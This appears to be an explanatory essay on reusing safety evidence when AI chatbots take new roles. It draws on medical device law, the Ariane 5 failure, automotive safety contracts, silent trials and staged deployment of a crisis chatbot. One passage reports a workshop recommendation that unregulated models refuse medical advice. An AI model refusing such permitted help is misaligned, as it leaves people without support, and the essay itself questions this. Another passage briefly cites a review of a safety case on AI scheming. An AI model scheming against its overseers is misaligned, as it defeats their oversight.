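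Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, developers report on each model's most serious risks and explain why they consider them acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds. A material change in how people use the model, or in the products built on it, can be such a reason even if the model stays the same. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

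The Code also allows some reuse. A developer can do less work on a model that is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed. It needs to show that the new model raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, and has no known differences that would increase the risk. These are reasonable conditions for carrying evidence from one model to another. But the Code covers large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a hospital couldn't use such an assessment to decide whether a model can safely advise its patients.

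### Models with no single intended use

Medical device law works best when a product has one purpose, because regulators can check the evidence against that purpose. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and comfort someone in distress. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that such general capabilities conflict with how EU device law expects makers to manage risk. Developers usually say that their general models are not for clinical decisions, but the public increasingly uses them that way, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

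Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could stop a general model from acting as a medical device. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a healthcare professional without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. They then asked the models for help with five emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, and repeated each request five times.

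All 25 of GPT-4's replies and 13 of Llama-3's 25 gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment advice that would make software a medical device under FDA guidance. Adding 48 examples from that guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates. The models followed the instructions in their final answers about preventive care, so the failures were mainly in the highest-stakes cases.

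The models weren't necessarily wrong to answer, since telling a bystander to start CPR or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose, can save a life. Weissman and colleagues considered all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, where it doesn't help, and for a stroke, where it could be dangerous if the cause is bleeding. Newer models may give better advice and follow instructions more closely, but better advice would make people more likely to use a model as a medical device, even if its developer didn't intend that use.

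The FDA has since relaxed part of the standard, saying in January 2026 that it would ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a healthcare provider (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). Some of the replies in the study might therefore matter less to the agency today. The emergencies probably still would, because time-critical use can bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The revised guidance is not a fundamental deregulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance and a companion document on wellness products as promoting AI innovation, although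 neither specifically mentions AI.

Some researchers want regulators to classify a model by what it does. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, argue that device law should cover language models that act like therapists. A disclaimer would then no longer determine whether the law applies, but a capable general model can do some of the work of many devices. If every such ability made it a device, the developer would have to provide evidence for thousands of uses, including many that hardly anyone has tried.

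Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could authorise a model for "generalized" decision support, or approve the company instead of each product. They concede that nobody knows the best way to establish safety for such a broad use. Such an approval would also let regulators call a model validated without specifying for what use, which is the problem that test theorists warned about.

The difficulty is smaller when an organisation gives the model a particular job. A hospital that wants it to answer patients' questions at night can state the users, task, outcome and setting, and regulators can compare the evidence with that statement. The difficulty is also smaller for a specialised product. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should regulate it as a device.

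The hardest case is when a person asks a general chatbot about a lump, because no organisation has defined that role for the chatbot. But the developer can still find out that people use its product this way. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and a developer could use similar methods to identify the most common medical uses and test those first. That would leave rare uses untested, but it would be much more informative than a disclaimer.

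Stricter rules for specialised products could push people towards general ones. Participants in the MHRA's workshop feared that if a regulated health app declined too many questions, its users would instead ask a general-purpose chatbot that answered everything. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would remove the incentive to switch, but it would also take away help from people who have nowhere else to ask.

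## How to justify reuse: gap analysis, bridging studies and staged deployment

Engineers who build cars, trains and rockets often reuse parts that have worked well elsewhere, and they have methods for checking whether the old safety evidence still applies. An organisation can use similar methods to move an AI system to a new role without starting its testing from scratch. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows what can go wrong without such a check.

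### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and motion. The system's software was almost the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

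Part of this software aligned the sensors before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because on earlier rockets this let the launch team quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the engineers left it in, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

The alignment software converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed to a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

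The programmers had found seven numbers that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep them small enough. They were right about horizontal speed on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the assumption against the new rocket.

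The engineers tested the unit in harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. But in 1992 they decided not to include the real unit in their full-flight simulations, partly because they considered it already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. Further successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because that rocket's trajectory kept the number below the limit.

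The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software and checking it against the limits of the equipment. It also wanted suppliers of critical equipment to be required to declare those limits, much as a good model card lists out-of-scope uses.

### Safety elements out of context

The car industry has a formal procedure for this kind of reuse. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier must write down its assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever installs the component must check them against the real vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, the installer must work out what the mismatch affects, and may need to change the component or the vehicle, or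 choose another component.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues demonstrate this in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, using software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a stored position. They write each safety property as a contract, which guarantees some behaviour if certain assumptions hold. For example, one contract guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) of the stored position if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians and the hydraulics to 0.01.

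They then reuse the software in two loaders. The large one works on closed sites at tasks that need little precision. It doesn't meet the contract's assumptions, but this is acceptable because a slightly misplaced arm isn't dangerous there. The small loader often works in public places, where precision matters more, so it gets a better sensor and a check for corrupted data. The same component therefore needs different evidence in each machine, even though both belong to one product line.

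This is harder for AI systems because nobody can be sure of listing all the relevant assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after deployment, that the owner does not control model updates from outside suppliers, and that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, tools and users' workflow. A written list is still useful, but an organisation also has to look for problems that are not on it.

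A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that every AI safety case state what would make the case invalid and which events require a new assessment, including a change in the scope of deployment. The reviewers criticise the Google DeepMind paper for not defining the system that the company would deploy, although it describes the models and tests. Without that definition, nobody can tell when the role has changed.

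### A procedure for reusing evidence

These methods suggest five steps for an organisation that wants to give an AI system a new role:

1. Write down what the old evidence showed and what it assumed about the users, task, outcome and setting.
2. Compare the old and new roles part by part. This is the gap analysis.
3. Decide whether to keep, adjust or replace each piece of evidence, and add anything the new role needs that the old one didn't.
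4. Test the gaps with bridging studies, which are smaller new studies of only what differs between the roles.
5. Deploy in stages, with a stopping rule set in advance.

Researchers can make the first step easier when they publish a trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that they state which people, tasks, settings and AI system their findings cover, and what further evidence would extend the findings beyond these.

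Suppose a charity has a scripted chatbot for preventing eating disorders and wants to use it for crisis support. Its main evidence is a trial like Tessa's, in which 350 young women at high risk used the chatbot. Assume that none of them came to serious harm. The crisis service would have 70,000 users a year, many of them already ill or suicidal.

| Evidence from the prevention role | Decision | Reason |
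|---|---|---|
| The chatbot sends only text that its designers wrote | Keep | This doesn't depend on who the users are, as long as the supplier can't change the software unannounced |
| Concerns about weight fell more than on a waiting list | Adjust | The result applies only to users who resemble the trial's participants |
| In a test, the chatbot's detector flagged 90% of messages that showed suicide risk | Adjust | The charity must recalculate false alerts and misses for the higher base rate, then check the 90% on real messages from the service |
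| A monthly review of conversations found few errors | Replace | Users will ask their own questions, and a month is too long to wait in a crisis |
| None of the 350 users came to serious harm | Replace | The trial was small and excluded people who were already ill |

The table covers only evidence that the charity already has. The charity also needs to work backward from the new role, as Reiss recommends for medical evidence, and ask what crisis support requires. It has never tested whether the chatbot can get a suicidal person to talk to a human, because the prevention course didn't depend on it. An organisation that only sorts its old evidence could overlook a gap like this, as Ariane 5's engineers overlooked the new trajectory.

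### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

The rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of unharmed users, known as the rule of three, comes from a short calculation. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that none of n users is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

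The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 350 users, the limit is about 0.86%. If the same limit applied to the crisis service, up to 600 of its 70,000 users could be seriously harmed each year. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the charity would need about 30,000 users with no serious harm. If one of the 30,000 were harmed, the limit would rise to about 1 in 6,300.

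Even the figure of 600 is too reassuring for the crisis service, because the rule applies only to users like those in the trial. The rule also requires knowing what happened to every user, so researchers can't count participants they lose touch with as unharmed.

The charity can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on emergencies. If 1 in 10 people who contact the service has an emergency, the charity would have to observe about 3,000 ordinary contacts to see 300 emergencies, and any the chatbot missed would leave a real person in danger. The charity could instead test the chatbot on 300 realistic emergencies. If the chatbot recognises all of them, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100, which could still mean up to 70 of the service's 7,000 emergencies a year.

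Failure-free use in an old role can sometimes reduce how much new testing is necessary. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much this evidence should count when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, assessors start out 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. They are also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because a smaller share of its scenarios are difficult (9% against 14%).

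The assessors want to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they can be at least 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the figure to 89.9%. The winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 more summer scenarios would, so each one counts, on average, for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. Further winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

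This credit requires good reasons to believe that the new setting is no worse than the old one. The charity has none, because people in crisis are in more danger than the women in its trial. The calculation would be more useful for a move in the opposite direction. A chatbot's long, well-monitored safety record on a crisis line could count towards its safety in a prevention course, though not towards its benefit there.

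### Two chatbots tested for a new role

Researchers have run trials of chatbots for people who already have eating disorders. In both studies below, they used a chatbot made for that role and measured outcomes relevant to it.

Sharp and colleagues tested ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot for people in Australia who were waiting for eating-disorder treatment. People who had recovered from eating disorders and health professionals helped design it, and considered prewritten replies the safest option. The researchers gave 30 people a half-hour session with the chatbot and sent 30 others links to information on the same topics, which is a more demanding comparison than a waiting list with no support.

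On a scale from 0 to 6, average eating-disorder symptoms fell from 4.0 to 3.1 over three months in the chatbot group, and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the control group. The result after one month (3.5 versus 3.9) is easier to interpret, because about half of each group had started treatment by then. After three months, 28 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 in the control group, so treatment may explain part of the later difference.

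The difference in how many people started treatment is promising but uncertain (p = 0.042). Everyone who hadn't started mentioned money, which a chatbot can't provide, although four of the nine in the control group also doubted they could recover. The paper's abstract lists depression among the benefits, but the change in depression did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.251).

The trial provides little evidence about safety in a crisis. A doctor had assessed every participant, and the researchers excluded anyone at high medical or psychiatric risk. The chatbot's risk alert went off once, and the participant said this was an accident. Even if none of 30 users came to serious harm, the true rate could still be 10%, by the rule of three. The results support offering the chatbot to people who are waiting for treatment and have been assessed by a doctor.

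A team at Washington University in St. Louis, where researchers had helped develop Tessa, built a chatbot to encourage people with eating disorders to seek treatment. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues tested it with 205 people who were not in treatment and whose answers to an online screening questionnaire indicated an eating disorder (*Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*). They randomly assigned participants to receive up to four components: education about eating disorders, motivational interviewing (helping people find their own reasons to change), personalised recommendations of services, and repeated check-ins.

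Only the check-ins increased the use of mental health services. Participants found the chatbot more helpful when it included motivational interviewing or personalised recommendations, but neither significantly affected whether they sought care. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, they might have kept the wrong components. Education had no effect on any of the outcomes, so a team can't assume that the teaching material in a prevention course will get people who are already ill into treatment.

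### Local revalidation and silent trials

A system may need new tests when it moves to another site, even if its job stays the same. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recommend that hospitals test a predictive model on their own data before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that success at a few other hospitals can't replace local testing, because two hospitals may have similar patients but different equipment and ways of working. Epic's first sepsis model is one example of this problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of the company's models performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own.

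Hospitals can do part of this testing with a silent trial, in which the system processes real cases as they arrive but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. The system therefore can't affect anyone's care, and researchers can compare its output with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images set aside from the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys, it flagged every kidney as needing surgery, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

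The new patients were younger, and more of the affected kidneys were on the right side. The researchers adjusted the model for both differences, but its AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model with the new data, and its AUC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

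A gap analysis would probably have listed the patients' ages but not the file format. Silent trials can therefore find differences that nobody thought to check. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, adds that these trials can expose broken data connections. They can also reveal that researchers chose the original test cases using information that wouldn't be available at prediction time.

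Hospitals are starting to use silent trials in staged deployments. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system in England's National Health Service that first ran with its results hidden from radiologists. The team used what it learned to configure the system and prepare the safety case.

The quality of silent trials varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the system's output against what clinicians established about the patients. There were no formal guidelines. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a group called Project CANAIRI is developing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become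 mandatory for AI tools in medicine.

Silent trials are less informative for chatbots than for models that read images. A chatbot can silently draft a reply to each message that a counsellor receives, so testers can check whether it recognises emergencies and recommends suitable services. But the user's next message will respond to the counsellor, so testers can't know what the user would have written to the chatbot. A silent trial also can't show whether users would trust the chatbot or follow its advice.

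### Stages and a stopping rule

The charity could move its chatbot towards crisis support in four stages:

| Stage | What the chatbot does | Who protects the user | What the charity learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Replies to test conversations written by counsellors | There are no real users | How often it misses emergencies or gives wrong referrals |
| Silent trial | Drafts replies that only testers see | Counsellors answer as usual | Whether it copes with real messages |
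| Supervised use | Answers requests for information about treatment | A counsellor follows each conversation and can take over | Whether people follow its referrals |
| Limited independence | Replies to people who would otherwise wait, and passes emergencies to staff | Counsellors on call | Whether it is better than waiting, and whether less common harms appear |

The charity should expand the chatbot's role only after reviewing the results of each stage. Simulation alone might rule out using the chatbot for crisis support, but the charity could still consider it for referrals, which would be a smaller change of role.

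Testing only the gaps saves work, but the parts may fail when combined. The detector might work well and the counsellors respond quickly, yet users might leave during the handover. The later stages therefore have to test the whole service. After the Ariane 5 accident, the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced a similar change, with deliberate overlaps between tests of the equipment, the rocket's stages and the whole system, and wider use of real components in simulations.

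The stopping rule should specify which results will end a stage and who has the authority to end it. For example, the charity could suspend supervised use if the chatbot misses three of the first 100 emergencies. A chatbot that misses 1 in 100 emergencies would trigger this rule about 8% of the time, while one that misses 1 in 20 would trigger it about 88% of the time. If the chatbot misses only two, the charity can continue the stage but shouldn't conclude the chatbot is safe, because the true miss rate could still be about 6%. The rule is acceptable only while counsellors are watching and can help the people the chatbot misses.

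If the charity dismisses its counsellors when the chatbot starts, withdrawing the chatbot will leave people with no service. When NEDA withdrew its chatbot Tessa, for example, it still closed its helpline. An organisation should keep the old service running until it has evidence that the new one can replace it.

### The cost of waiting

New studies take time, and people go without help in the meantime. Developers also update AI models so often that a long trial may finish after the tested version has been replaced. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials of AI are expensive. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford even local checks. According to the University of Minnesota, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, and hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to do so.

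This objection is strong against repeating a full trial for every role, but much weaker against testing only the gaps in the existing evidence. Counsellors can write test conversations without waiting for a trial to recruit patients, and Kwong and colleagues ran their first silent trial in about five months. If several organisations want to use the same system in similar roles, they can share the cost and then each run a smaller local check.

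Staged deployment also lets people get help while the charity collects evidence. When the service is too busy to reply to everyone, it could offer a conversation with the chatbot to a randomly chosen group of the people who would otherwise wait. Nobody would lose access to a counsellor, and the charity would learn whether the chatbot is better than waiting. The charity would still have to pass emergencies in both groups to staff.

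A simple calculation can help decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the charity thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot would help 5 of every 100 users and a 40% chance that it would harm 5 of every 100. If it launches the chatbot for 70,000 people a year, it can expect to help 700 more people than it harms in the first year. If it first runs an eight-week test that gives the right answer, it can launch only if the chatbot helps, and can expect to help about 1,780 people in the remaining 44 weeks. (All these figures are invented.)

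With these numbers, launching immediately is better only if the charity is already at least 87% sure that the chatbot helps. The calculation gives help and harm equal weight and assumes that nobody would notice the harm after an untested launch. The charity should be surer than that before skipping the test if the possible harm includes deaths, but could be less sure if staff would quickly notice a problem and withdraw the chatbot.

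No organisation can observe 30,000 users before launch, so some evidence about rare harms has to come from monitoring afterwards. The charity should therefore limit how many people use the chatbot at first and follow up as many of them as it can.

### When lighter evidence is enough

Lighter evidence is easiest to defend when someone will catch the system's mistakes before they do harm. For example, a hospital whose clinicians already check AI-drafted replies to patients could extend the software to another department after a short silent trial, if clinicians there also have the time and knowledge to check the drafts.

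A smaller role can also need less new evidence. If a chatbot has worked well for students at several universities, another similar university can reasonably offer it after checking that its own students are comparable and that the chatbot gives the correct referral numbers. Drug regulators make a similar judgement when they accept adult trials as part of the evidence for using a drug in children. Reuse is safer still when the benefit is large enough to leave a wide margin for error, as with aspirin after a heart attack.

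The amount of testing needed also depends on whether people can still get the help they had before. After a limited test, the charity might reasonably offer its chatbot's course on body image to people waiting for a counsellor, as long as they keep their place in the queue and can reach a person in an emergency. They could still waste time or read something upsetting, so the charity would need to monitor the conversations. If it closed its counselling service and sent everyone to the chatbot, that test would not be enough, because people in crisis would depend on abilities that nobody had tested.
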